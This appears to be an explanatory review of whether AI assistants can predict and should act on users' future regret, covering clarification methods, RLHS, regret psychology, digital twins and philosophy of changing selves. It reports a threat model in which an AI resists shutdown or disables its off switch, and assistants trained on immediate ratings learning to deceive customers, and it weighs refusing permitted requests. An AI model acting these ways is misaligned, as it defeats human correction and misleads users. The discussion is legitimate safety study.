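Many earlier methods keep asking whichever question would most reduce uncertainty until the uncertainty is low enough. REVOIR ignores uncertainty that would not affect the result. For example, if the same actor had played Santa in every version, REVOIR would not need to ask which version the user meant.

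The researchers tested it on ambiguous questions, with one language model playing the user and another scoring the final answers from 0 to 1. The assistant's first answer ended the conversation in one version of the test, while the user could correct it in the other. These results are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. REVOIR and the information-gain method could use the same number of words before messages were penalized.

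| Method | Questions, answer final | Score, answer final | Questions + corrections, user can correct | Score, user can correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.18 | 0.550 | 2.40 + 1.23 | 0.569 |
| Ask to gain information, less message costs | 8.18 | 0.529 | 7.77 + 1.48 | 0.556 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 + 1.95 | 0.541 |
| ReAct (the model alternates reasoning and acting) | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 + 0.64 | 0.568 |
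| Answer without asking | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |

When users could correct mistakes, REVOIR asked fewer than half as many questions and did slightly better. This matches the recycle bin example, where a question is unnecessary because a mistake is easy to undo. The total number of questions and corrections also fell at every word limit except the lowest, where it rose from 1.94 to 2.24. ReAct asked more questions when corrections were possible, even though they were less necessary.

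The gains in accuracy were modest. A model that was given the right answer and only had to rephrase it scored 0.62. When corrections were available, REVOIR and ReAct had almost equal scores, but REVOIR interrupted the user less. When the first answer was final, REVOIR's best score was 0.553. A version of ReAct that generated 20 responses at each step and chose among them scored 0.564, but it used more than three times as much text as REVOIR.

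With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering directly with some reasoning beat every method that asked questions. The model often listed every film the user might have meant, along with its actors, so the answer the user wanted was included. An assistant can do this with a trivia question, but not when the possible meanings call for incompatible actions, such as deleting a photograph or keeping it.

The second test used simulated household tasks, such as preparing an omelette for someone with unstated preferences, who might want non-dairy milk or their drinks served first. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users included in those examples and 56.0% for new users, so it still missed more than 40% in both cases. A model trained specifically for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an assistant that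 always asked, by about 6 percentage points, even though REVOIR had to ask all its questions before starting work and the others could ask as they went along.

All the users in these experiments were simulated. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked people to read 89 of the question-answering conversations and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72. The researchers also made some simulated users inattentive, so that one reply in five was something like "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR kept most of its advantage. But an inattentive reply contains little information, whereas a yes from someone who will regret the result is misleading.

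REVOIR is also designed to find out what a person means, but people can mean exactly what they say and still regret it later. If someone clearly wants their photographs deleted, REVOIR as tested has nothing left to clarify. To anticipate regret, it would have to score results by the person's later judgement, and the language model would need to forecast that judgement as well as interpret the request.

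### When the machine becomes certain

The case for asking depends on the machine's uncertainty, so it weakens as the machine learns. In the worked example, the assistant stops asking once it is more than 99% sure that the person will be content. Not asking saves time if the assistant is right, but it also removes the assistant's best chance of discovering that it is wrong.

*Updated deference*, which sets out an objection from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, argues that making a very capable machine uncertain about its goal is a poor way to keep it under control. Suppose a machine lets people switch it off because they know more than it does about its true goal. It would do better to stay on, learn as much as it can by observing people, and then pursue the goal itself. Since it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off even while it is still uncertain.

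Designers cannot easily avoid the problem by making the goal impossible to learn from people's behaviour. The machine has a reason to defer to people only if it believes their decisions reflect the right goal, and then it can learn the goal from those decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a related weakness in their own model, where the person's use of the off switch is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself.

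Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that is convinced people want a universe full of paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. It asks people their favourite colour, then kills everyone and makes red paperclips. The AI asks about the wrong thing because its model excludes the possibility that people don't want paperclips.

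Russell replied in the same article that a machine could be certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. A machine that starts with weak assumptions would act cautiously, keep observing and ask permission. He added that continuing to observe is also an action, and that the machine should announce it first unless the observation is guaranteed to be harmless. If the machine's final model gave people just 0.1% less than the possible benefit, they would probably be far better off than without its help.

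Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen before it is certain. He believes that any learning rule people now know how to write would leave the machine far from human values at that point. People would not need to correct a machine with a perfect rule, but they still would not be able to. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a model of human preferences that is wrong and impossible to correct.

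The simulations by Milli and colleagues show how a milder version of the paperclip problem could arise. Suppose an assistant's model of people who delete photographs of a former partner includes grief and anger but not the wish for a clean break. The assistant may interpret each new request as further evidence of distress and become more confident that the person will regret the deletion. Russell's weak assumptions would prevent this if they covered every reason a person might have, but a working system can consider only a limited number. REVOIR considered five interpretations at a time in the question-answering tests. A separate safeguard could limit the damage, such as a rule that the assistant must carry out a deletion after a warning and a second request, whatever it predicts.

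## Whether an AI can predict what a person will regret

The calculation in the photograph example depended on knowing how many people would regret the deletion and how many of those would say yes anyway. A real assistant has to estimate both numbers. It could ask the person, learn from what other people thought of similar results, or build a model of the person from their past answers and choices.

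### People's forecasts of their own regret

People tend to overestimate how strongly future events will affect them and for how long. In 2004 the psychologists Gilbert, Morewedge, Risen and Wilson ran two studies to test whether this holds for regret. At a subway station, people who had not yet missed a train predicted that they would feel more regret if they missed it narrowly than if they missed it by a wide margin. But people who had narrowly missed a train reported no more regret than those who had missed one by a wide margin. *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined* (Fernandez-Duque and Landers, 2008) describes and challenges both studies.

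The other study used a game from the television show *The Price Is Right*. Players made two different guesses at the price order of a set of household products, then bet on one of them for a chance to win a T-shirt worth $40. Some predicted how much regret they would feel if their other guess turned out to be right. Others were told that it was right and reported their regret three minutes later. Players expected a near miss to cause more regret than a clear loss, but those who lost narrowly reported no more regret than those who lost clearly.

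Fernandez-Duque and Landers suspected that the losers had persuaded themselves to feel less regret. The losers had been promised a sticker worth about a dollar as a consolation prize and had three minutes to get over the loss. So the researchers ran the game again with 92 students, a $10 prize, no sticker and no delay. Students marked their regret on a 225-millimetre line.

| | Other guess was right (near miss) | Both guesses were wrong |
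|---|---|---|
| Imagined the loss | 104.4 mm | 69.3 mm |
| Experienced the loss | 145.5 mm | 66.1 mm |

This time people underestimated their regret after a near miss, and they acted on that regret. In a card game that followed, 78% of those who had experienced a near miss turned down a risky extra card, compared with 33% of those who had only imagined one. The students who imagined losing knew that no money was at stake, which might have lowered their predictions, but another group played for real before making their predictions, and they expected even less regret (86.7 mm).

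The result is less secure than the table suggests. Near misses are unlikely, and 12 of the 30 students who experienced one suspected a trick. Fernandez-Duque and Landers excluded these 12 students, who had reported much less regret, 95 mm on average. Including them would lower the average to about 125 mm, which is still above the forecasts but by half as much.

Other experiments also differ on whether people overestimate or underestimate their later regret. Sevdalis and Harvey (2007) found in *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* that people who unexpectedly failed in a negotiation had predicted more regret than they felt, while students who got better marks than they expected had predicted slightly less than they felt. Fernandez-Duque and Landers conclude that studies in natural settings have consistently found overestimation, but laboratory experiments have produced mixed results.

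### Asking "Will you regret this?"

An assistant might not be able to correct people's forecasts of regret by scaling them all down by the same proportion. To match what the students felt, it would have to raise their forecasts for a near miss by about 39% and lower their forecasts for a clear loss by about 5%. It would need to know in advance which kind of disappointment was coming, and if it knew that, it would have less need of the person's forecast.

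Asking people to predict their regret can also change their decision. Fernandez-Duque and Landers cite earlier research in which imagining regret sometimes made people choose differently. Someone who overestimates their regret may give up something they would have been happy with. Fernandez-Duque and Landers also cite evidence that people underestimate their regret over following bad advice and overestimate their regret over refusing good advice. Both errors favour doing what the adviser recommends. If the same is true of advice from an AI system, a person may too readily drop a request that the system warns against.

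The answers still have some value, because the students correctly predicted that a near miss would feel worse than a clear loss, even though they misjudged by how much. The experiments also measured a feeling within minutes of a small loss, and people might be better at predicting their later judgement than the strength of a feeling. Until someone tests this, an assistant would probably learn more by asking about things people know now, such as whether they have another copy of the photographs.

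### Why immediate ratings reward false hopes

Forecasts also enter through training. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare an assistant's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A rating given straight after a conversation is partly a forecast, because the person has not yet experienced the result. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that an assistant can improve this forecast by making the person too optimistic, even if the result is no better.

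Their argument rests on two ways of valuing a conversation, which in simplified form are

foresight value = Σ *b*(*s*) × *u*(*s*)

hindsight value = Σ *P*(*s*) × *u*(*s*)

In both formulas, *s* is a possible state of the world, such as one where a television has 8K resolution, and *u*(*s*) is how well things turn out for the person in that state, given what they do after the conversation. The sum runs over all possible states. The two values differ only in their probabilities. *b*(*s*) is the probability the person gives *s* after talking to the assistant, so the assistant can influence it. *P*(*s*) comes from a world model, a system that predicts outcomes and can do so without seeing what the assistant told the person.

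For example, suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the only one in the shop is not 8K. A suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the assistant lies, the customer becomes 90% sure that the television is suitable and buys it.

| What the assistant says | What the customer does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
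| "It has 8K" | Buys it | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 | −1 |
| "It doesn't have 8K" | Leaves | 0 | 0 |

Training on foresight rewards the assistant for lying, while training on hindsight rewards it for telling the truth, even if the world model is imperfect. If the model gave the television a 20% chance of being 8K, the lie would score 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is still worse than the truth. The assistant can't improve that score by lying more convincingly, because its words do not affect *P*(*s*). But if the world model gave the television more than a 50% chance, the lie would score higher than the truth. Hindsight training therefore removes the reward for misleading people only if the world model predicts what happens to them well enough.

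Real consequences take time and can hurt people, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), works as follows:

1. A language model plays a customer with a particular requirement, who asks the assistant about three products. Only the assistant can see the full details.
2. The customer chooses one of the products or none.
3. The world model reveals the outcome, such as whether the product meets the requirement.
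4. The customer compares two conversations of this kind and says which service was better. Training moves the assistant towards the preferred one.

Ordinary training skips the third step. In the simulations, Liang and colleagues scored the true result as 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product did not meet the requirement, and otherwise as the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. After ordinary training, one small model, Llama 2 7B, reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the true result fell to −0.71. After training with hindsight, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the true result was 0.18. When the small model also served as its own world model, the true result was 0.12, so even rough predictions of the outcome prevented most of the harm.

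### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people, this time using Llama 3 8B. They gave each of 10 shopping scenarios to 20 people, half of whom used the assistant with ordinary training and half the one trained with hindsight. Each participant saw a list of products with hidden features and received a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They could ask about that feature or the price, and the assistant replied with answers generated beforehand. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it, with returns measured by the regret rate.

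| | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True result | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked only at those would not have noticed that one assistant was misleading its customers. For the assistant with ordinary training, these ratings did not correlate significantly with how well people did.

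The experiment shows that training can prevent a good deal of regret, but it tested only one of the three sources of regret, missing facts. The researchers fixed each buyer's requirement in advance, so nobody could discover that they had never really needed 8K or change their mind about what mattered. Neither assistant had to predict whether a given person would feel regret. The hindsight assistant did better because it told people the truth and let them choose, which supports warning people more than overriding them.

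Returns also miss the regrets of people who bought nothing. These people learned nothing new about the product they nearly chose, but they may still have wondered about it. *The One That Got Away* reports that people were more likely to feel regret when they did not see how a rejected option would have turned out than when they did. Its explanation is that they overestimate what they missed. A record of regret therefore depends partly on what people find out, and more information can sometimes reduce regret.

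The delay was also short. Liang and colleagues proved that when two assistants are compared using ratings given after *N* steps, the estimated difference between them is off by at most γ^(*N*+1) × *R* / (1 − γ), where *R* is the gap between the best and worst possible results of a single step, and γ, a number below 1, is how much each step counts relative to the one before. With γ at 0.9, the maximum error is about 3.1 × *R* after 10 steps and 0.05 × *R* after 50. Hindsight becomes accurate only once it covers most of the period that matters to the person. A rating collected a week after an assistant deletes someone's photographs would be weak evidence of how they will feel in three years.

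### Learning from what people choose

Nearly all the shoppers who needed 8K would have regretted the same television. But only some people will miss photographs of a former partner, so an assistant needs evidence about the individual. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares two kinds of evidence it might use: what people say they want and what they have chosen before.

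Between February and April 2026, participants in the experiment chose one gamble from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them with real money at stake. They could look at their earlier choices while writing. They then made 13 new choices, without being told that these would be used to test the AI. For each of the 267 people in the final analysis, Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the written instructions and another the 13 earlier choices, and counted how many of the new choices each copy predicted correctly.

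| What the AI had to go on | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Out of 13 questions, the AI got about 8.5 right with no information about the person, 9.2 with their instructions and 9.6 (74%) with their earlier choices. Most of its success therefore came from general patterns in how people choose. A standard economic model fitted to the same earlier choices scored 75%, so the AI missed little that the model could find. Seeing just two earlier choices was as useful as reading the instructions, provided the choices were not easy ones.

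Ellis and Huang think people find it hard to put their preferences into words. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as the human ones and more likely to mention expected value. Both agents also predicted people less accurately the more often their choices broke a standard rule of economic theory, but the agent with written instructions lost more accuracy. For example, someone might take a small prize for certain over an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The odds have only been divided by four, so the theory expects the same preference both times.

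Participants could not reliably tell which agent was more accurate for them. Excluding those for whom the agents tied, 56% handed their decisions to the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. Of all participants, 28% would have done better with their written instructions, so always relying on past behaviour would be the wrong rule for them.

When Ellis and Huang gave agents both kinds of evidence and the two conflicted, the agents' decisions depended on which company had made them. Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 49%. The researchers suggest that the companies' training methods explain the difference, though they did not test this. An assistant may therefore already lean towards or away from stated wishes even if nobody decided that it should.

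The experiment measured what people chose next, which can differ sharply from what they are later glad they chose. Suppose someone has sent five angry messages at midnight and regretted all five. An assistant that learns only from their choices will correctly predict that they want to send a sixth. To predict that they will regret it, the assistant needs to know what they thought of the earlier messages the next morning. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when people act against their own long-term aims, it may be unclear which preference an AI should match.

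### Models of particular people

Researchers have tried to capture more of a person in a "digital twin", a language model that receives one individual's answers to many questions and predicts their answers to new ones. The best-known results, from agents that Park and colleagues built from interviews with real people, look impressive and are summarized in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026). Because people do not always repeat their own answers, the researchers divided each agent's accuracy by how accurately the person repeated their answers two weeks later. If a person repeats 80% of their answers and the agent correctly predicts 68%, the agent scores 0.85.

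On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, agents built from interviews scored 0.83, and 0.86 when also given survey answers. Agents given only age, sex and other demographic facts scored 0.74. In economic games, where people had to act instead of giving opinions, the score was 0.66.

For another project, Twin-2K-500, researchers asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions each. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the project's digital twins, which are LLM simulations of the participants, correctly predicted 71.7% of answers. That is 87.7% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers when they retook the test. But the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers examined.

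These scores can overstate how well twins capture the individual. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested twins on new kinds of questions, with a measure that gives partial credit for close answers. Twins given hundreds of a person's answers about their personality and past decisions scored 0.748, barely above the 0.746 for twins given only demographic facts. Random answers scored 0.629.

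Park's interviews did add something, perhaps because a two-hour conversation about someone's life covers many of the attitudes that social surveys measure. A request to delete photographs is more like the new questions in the *Funhouse Mirrors* tests, since an assistant will rarely have seen the person face the same choice.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality. Models predicted people's questionnaire answers from text those people had written, and in many cases the predictions were close to what one would guess about anybody. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. According to the study, a low average error does not show that a model has understood the individual.

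Overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of how well an AI predicts regret, because regret is often uncommon. If 95 out of 100 people are content after deleting a folder, an assistant that always predicts contentment is right 95% of the time but never identifies anyone who will be sorry. A better test is whether it can identify some of the other five.

One practical response is to use a twin only when it is confident. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a twin answered survey questions for online workers when it was more than 75% confident and passed the rest to the workers. It answered 51.1% of the questions. An assistant could treat forecasts of regret the same way, but its confidence would first have to match how often those forecasts were right. That is harder to check for regret than for survey answers.

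### Predicting regret itself

Fewer studies cover regret in everyday life. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) tries to predict which social media sessions people will regret, using information about the situation and readings from wearable sensors. Its 21 participants rated their regret from 1 to 7 across 1,445 sessions. About 20% of the variation in ratings came from stable differences between people, and the rest came from differences between sessions for the same person.

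So knowing that someone is prone to regret is little help in predicting whether they will regret this particular session. A system would also need information about the occasion, such as how late it is or what the person was meant to be doing. Some of the 80% must be noise that no system can predict, since nobody uses a seven-point scale with perfect consistency. Regret over half an hour of scrolling may also follow a different pattern from regret over a resignation or a deleted folder.

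An assistant learns much of what it knows about the circumstances of a decision from the conversation, which can mislead it. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) gave six commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, three rash plans to assess. In one, a user with about 500 followers, $75 a month from essays and six months of savings wanted to quit their job to write full time. The user sounded certain and then pushed back against the model's reply. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' endorsement averaged 18.6 in an unemotional conversation and 31.5 when the user also expressed distress.

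The models remained fairly cautious, but the user's distress gave them no new information about the user's savings. If anything, a decision made in distress seems more likely to end in regret. The study measured encouragement and didn't track real decisions, so the models might have predicted the trouble and still replied kindly. Either way, a developer who wants reliable forecasts would probably benefit from having the assistant make them separately from its reply to the user.

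### What would settle the matter

None of this evidence covers the case that matters, in which an AI system forecasts regret before a real decision and the person judges that decision months later. The shopping experiment used real people, but their needs were invented and the delay was only minutes. The twins predicted people's answers and choices, not what people thought of those choices afterwards.

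A direct test would be simple but slow. Before carrying out each important request from a volunteer, an assistant would record the probability that the volunteer would later think it should not have done so. The forecast would be hidden from the volunteer, since seeing it could change both the decision and the later judgement. The assistant would carry out every request so that researchers could compare the forecasts with what volunteers later thought.

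Researchers would need to ask for the person's judgement more than once. Gilovich and Medvec proposed in 1994 that people regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long run. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this work, by Yeung and Feldman in 2022. Three of their studies supported the pattern, with weaker effects, and another did not. If the pattern is real, refusing requests would look wiser in a follow-up after a month than in one after ten years.

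The assistant's forecasts would have to beat simple baselines such as the person's own forecast and the average regret rate for that type of request. One standard measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting regret as 1 and no regret as 0, so lower is better. Suppose people regret 100 out of 1,000 requests. A system that forecasts a 10% chance of regret every time scores 0.090. Another system gives 100 of the requests a 50% chance of regret, and people regret 50 of them. If it gives the other 900 their true rate of about 5.6%, it scores 0.072.

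If an AI refused 100 requests because it predicted that people would regret them, and half of those predictions were right, it would spare 50 people something they would have regretted and deny another 50 something they would have been glad of. It would also still carry out 50 requests that people regretted, because it had failed to predict those regrets. Predicting regret this accurately would be a real achievement, but it would justify a warning much more readily than a refusal, unless the regrets were much more serious than the disappointments.

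Medical research shows that the follow-up is feasible. *Function drives 1‐year decision regret in radical prostatectomy* surveyed 419 men in Germany and Austria before they had their prostates removed because of cancer and again a year later. In the later survey, 54% said that their erectile function was worse than they had expected, yet regret about the operation averaged only 9 on a scale from 0 to 100. A system that had correctly predicted the side effect and assumed that regret would follow would have been wrong about many of these men, perhaps because they still thought the operation was worth it. The study did not include forecasts of regret made before the surgery, either by the patients or by an AI system.

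## Whether later judgement has authority over a present wish

Even if an assistant could predict regret perfectly, whether it should act on the prediction would remain an open question. Suppose someone asks it to delete every photograph of a former partner, and repeats the request after a warning that these are the only copies. The assistant knows for certain that in three years this person will regret the deletion if it complies, and will be glad to have the photographs if it refuses. Whether this is a reason to refuse depends partly on why the person's view will change.

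### Missing facts and changed values

If the owner has merely forgotten that the folder also contains the last pictures of their grandmother, the assistant can mention it. The owner will then probably make today the judgement they would otherwise have made later, so nobody has to decide whether a future view outranks a present one.

Now suppose the owner has forgotten nothing, but wants a clean break today and in three years will care more about having a record of their twenties. If the assistant warns them that they will be sorry, they can believe the warning and still want the photographs gone. The two views then conflict even when the owner knows everything the assistant knows.

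### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often decide what to do now by predicting how they will feel later. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives an example from her own life. She was deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film, and concluded that she should work because she would be glad the next day if she did. That seems sensible. But a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can also correctly predict that she will love the child and be glad she had it. By the same reasoning she should conceive now, and almost nobody thinks she should.

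Harman traces the reasoning to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and don't expect to be in a worse position to judge, you should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter doesn't change. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change, because we come to love different people. The young mother reasonably prefers a world that contains her child, even if she accepts that her life would have gone better had she waited. Before she conceives, there is no child for her to love, so she doesn't have that reason to prefer it.

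In Harman's other main example, parents who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby may later be glad they did, because they love the adult whom deafness helped to shape. Harman thinks their gladness would be reasonable, but that they should still have chosen the implant. Many deaf people reject her assumption that being deaf is worse than hearing, though the case of the fourteen-year-old does not depend on it.

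Asking which choice would make the person gladder does not help. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely support them. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would love the child so much that she would be gladder to have had it than she would ever be to have stopped at four.

### "I'll be sorry I did it"

One could argue in the same way from regret, that the owner should keep the photographs because they will be sorry to have deleted them. Harman considers a principle that covers cases like this, where a person would be glad of one choice and would regret the other. None of her examples refutes it, since the mother and the parents would be glad either way. A counterexample would need what she calls a reasonable aversion, which makes someone reasonably wish they had not done something even though they should have done it and it turned out for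 the best. She considers torture, but someone who endured it to save their child could hardly wish they had not. She finds no convincing case and leaves the question open.

The photographs might offer a milder candidate. Perhaps deleting them allows the owner to get over the relationship, and three years later, calm again, they miss pictures they could not have borne to keep. But an owner who understood that the deletion had helped might miss the pictures without wishing they had kept them. Harman uses "regret" only for an overall preference that one had acted differently, so merely missing the pictures would not count.

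Harman still thinks that "I'll be glad I did it" is usually good evidence, unless the gladness would be unreasonable, rest on misleading information, or come from a love or an identity that the choice itself creates. Much the same tests apply to predicted regret, so an assistant has to predict the reason for the regret as well as the regret itself. If the owner will be sorry because they wrongly come to believe the photographs were worth a fortune, the prediction gives the assistant little reason to hesitate.

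The assistant also needs to predict whether the person would regret the alternative. *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), by the philosopher Krister Bykvist, describes someone who will prefer being single if they marry and prefer being married if they stay single. An assistant that checked only the option this person asked for would predict regret and advise against it either way.

### Why a future wish should count now

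*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) questions whether future desires have authority over present ones by comparing them with past desires. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this whether or not the desire lasted. He later lost the desire, though he thought no less of poetry. Few people would say that his past desire gave him a strong reason to keep writing poems. If he may ignore a desire because he no longer has it, it is hard to explain why he must give full weight to one he does not have yet.

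This challenges people who think that a rational person weighs all the desires of their life equally, but it does not prove that future desires count for nothing. One possible reply is that the owner will live through the years of missing the photographs, while nobody can now disappoint the child who wanted to be a poet. Yonatan Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, accepts that future reasons sometimes have authority over present decisions, though he thinks Parfit is only partly right about when people feel that authority.

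Parfit treats desires that rest on values or ideals differently. In an example he borrows from Thomas Nagel, a young man who loves risk and spontaneity expects to care in twenty years about security, status and wealth. Parfit argues that the young man cannot give those future values equal weight while he believes they are worthless. If he thought he would be wiser by then, he would in effect have changed his mind already. So if the owner is deleting the photographs on principle, perhaps believing it wrong to keep intimate pictures of someone who has left, the owner has no reason to defer to a later self who has dropped the principle.

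The owner may have no such principle and just find the pictures painful. Parfit observes that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want to do so only if they still feel like it then. The owner may likewise want the photographs gone only for as long as they hurt, and an archive they never see would fully satisfy that wish. The assistant can find out by asking, "Would you want these gone even if they stopped upsetting you?" If the owner says yes, the wish is unconditional and the archive would not satisfy it.

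Parfit mostly discusses what people have reason to do in their own lives, whereas an assistant acts for someone else. He says that when we work out what would be best for a person, we should give no extra weight to what they want now. But he adds that overriding that present desire may still be wrong, because it would infringe their autonomy. An assistant could therefore conclude both that keeping the photographs would be better for the owner and that it should still delete them.

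A person can also try to make an earlier wish binding on a later one. Parfit imagines a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit great estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he expects his ideals to fade, he signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse even if he asks. When he does ask, in middle age, Parfit thinks she could plausibly feel bound to the young man she married and regard her husband as a different, later self.

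Most of us ordinarily believe that a person of sound mind can always release someone from a promise made to them. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells the troops to ignore any later order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Suppose the owner of some photographs has agreed to a month's delay before an AI assistant deletes them, and has told it to ignore any change of heart. On this view, the assistant should still return the photographs if the owner calmly asks for them in the third week. A request made during addiction or extreme distress would be different, because these cloud judgement.

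### Experiences that change the chooser

L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, studies choices in which people cannot tell what their later view would be like from the inside. *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019), a summary of her book, defines a transformative experience as one that teaches you something you could learn only by having it and also changes what you care about. One of her examples is an invitation to become a vampire. Your vampire friends all say they love it, but you cannot imagine their life, and the bite may have altered what they want. Her real-life examples include having a child, joining the military and emigrating.

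A perfect forecast would not remove this difficulty. An assistant might correctly predict that someone would regret having a child, and even how much joy and strain they would feel, but they still would not know what being a parent would be like. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), Harman argues that a woman can still choose rationally by relying on what other people say about the value of motherhood. She discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses, since they may mistake being glad that their children exist for evidence that having them was the better choice. An assistant that learned about regret from parents' accounts would face the same problem.

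Asking which option people would approve of afterwards does not always settle which is better. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, examine the idea that a law or policy is good if it makes people better off in their own judgement. They argue that this test may have no single answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy with whichever option they chose.

Deleting photographs is not usually transformative in Paul's sense. Most adults have lost something they valued and can imagine missing it, so the owner can judge the choice fairly well. Her argument applies better to someone who asks an assistant to turn down a job abroad, though it doesn't settle who should decide.

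Farbod Akhlaghi, in *Transformative Experience and the Right to Revelatory Autonomy*, argues that the decision belongs to the present person because people have a moral right to discover who they will become through their own choices. On his view, others may interfere only if something outweighs that right, as it would if someone wanted to find out what a killing spree is like. The right is stronger for choices that are more likely to change a person's values, so it protects going to university more than trying a cheeseburger. Akhlaghi counts even rational persuasion as a possible violation, which would make a long, well-argued warning about the job abroad harder to justify than a short one. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* (2025) challenges every part of his account. One criticism is that his account deals no better than rival views with how little anyone can know in advance.

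### Rules for weighing different times

Bykvist and Richard Pettigrew have each proposed a rule for reaching a verdict without simply siding with the present or the future. The invented scores below illustrate their rules using the photographs. Each row shows how much the owner, at one time, values the photographs existing at each time. Having no photographs scores 0.

| | Photographs exist this year | Photographs exist in three years |
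|---|---|---|
| Owner now | −6 | −5 |
| Owner in three years | 0 | +8 |

Bykvist's 2006 article, *Prudence for Changing Selves*, argues that a person should choose between lives by how they would feel about each while living it, and that their attitudes to lives they do not lead are irrelevant. In the marriage example, suppose the person would rate marriage at 4 if married and single life at 3 if single. They should marry, even though they will then rate single life at 6 and envy their single friends. This rule largely excludes regret, because regret is an attitude to a life the person did not lead.

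He later developed a related idea called diagonalism, which Moreno (2025) describes and criticises in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*. Under diagonalism, how well someone is doing at a given time depends only on their attitudes at that time towards that time. In the table, these are the top-left and bottom-right scores. Keeping the photographs gives −6 now and +8 later, so keeping them comes out ahead by 2 if we simply add the scores.

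Bykvist supports diagonalism with cases like that of a person who dislikes their whole life when young and likes all of it when old. Suppose that when young they rate youth at −2 and old age at −4, and when old they rate the same periods at 2 and 4. Adding the two ratings of each period gives 0 for both, though the person's life has surely improved. Diagonalism counts only the rating the person gives each period while living through it, which gives −2 for youth and 4 for old age.

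Marina Moreno objects that people sometimes do care about other times. A young person who loves grapes does not much mind whether they will eat grapes when they are old, so it is natural to leave that preference out. But if they truly hate the idea of owning a certain ring in old age, she sees no reason to ignore this. The equivalent in the table is the −5. It should be left out if the owner would dislike having the photographs in three years' time only if they still felt as they do now. But if they want nobody, themselves included, ever to see the photographs again, the −5 counts, the total for keeping them is −3, and the assistant should delete them. Bykvist allows that such attitudes may affect how good a whole life is, though not how good any one period is, so the disagreement may matter less for a decision about a whole life.

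Pettigrew came to the question while deciding whether to adopt a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. His rule is to choose by a weighted average of what they value. For the photographs, the present owner scores keeping them at −11 and the later owner scores it at +8. With equal weights, the average is −1.5, so the photographs should go. They should stay if the present owner has less than about 42% of the weight.

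The answer therefore depends on the weights, which cannot be determined from a forecast. An owner who expects to live another fifty years might give the later selves most of the weight, or might give them little because they will be so different. An assistant that chose the weights would be deciding the question on which the present and later owner disagree. But it can make the disagreement smaller. If hiding the photographs raised the −6 to −1, keeping them in an archive would score +7 on the diagonal and +2 with all the scores included. It would also come out ahead by 1 on Pettigrew's average with equal weights.

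### When people are content with too little

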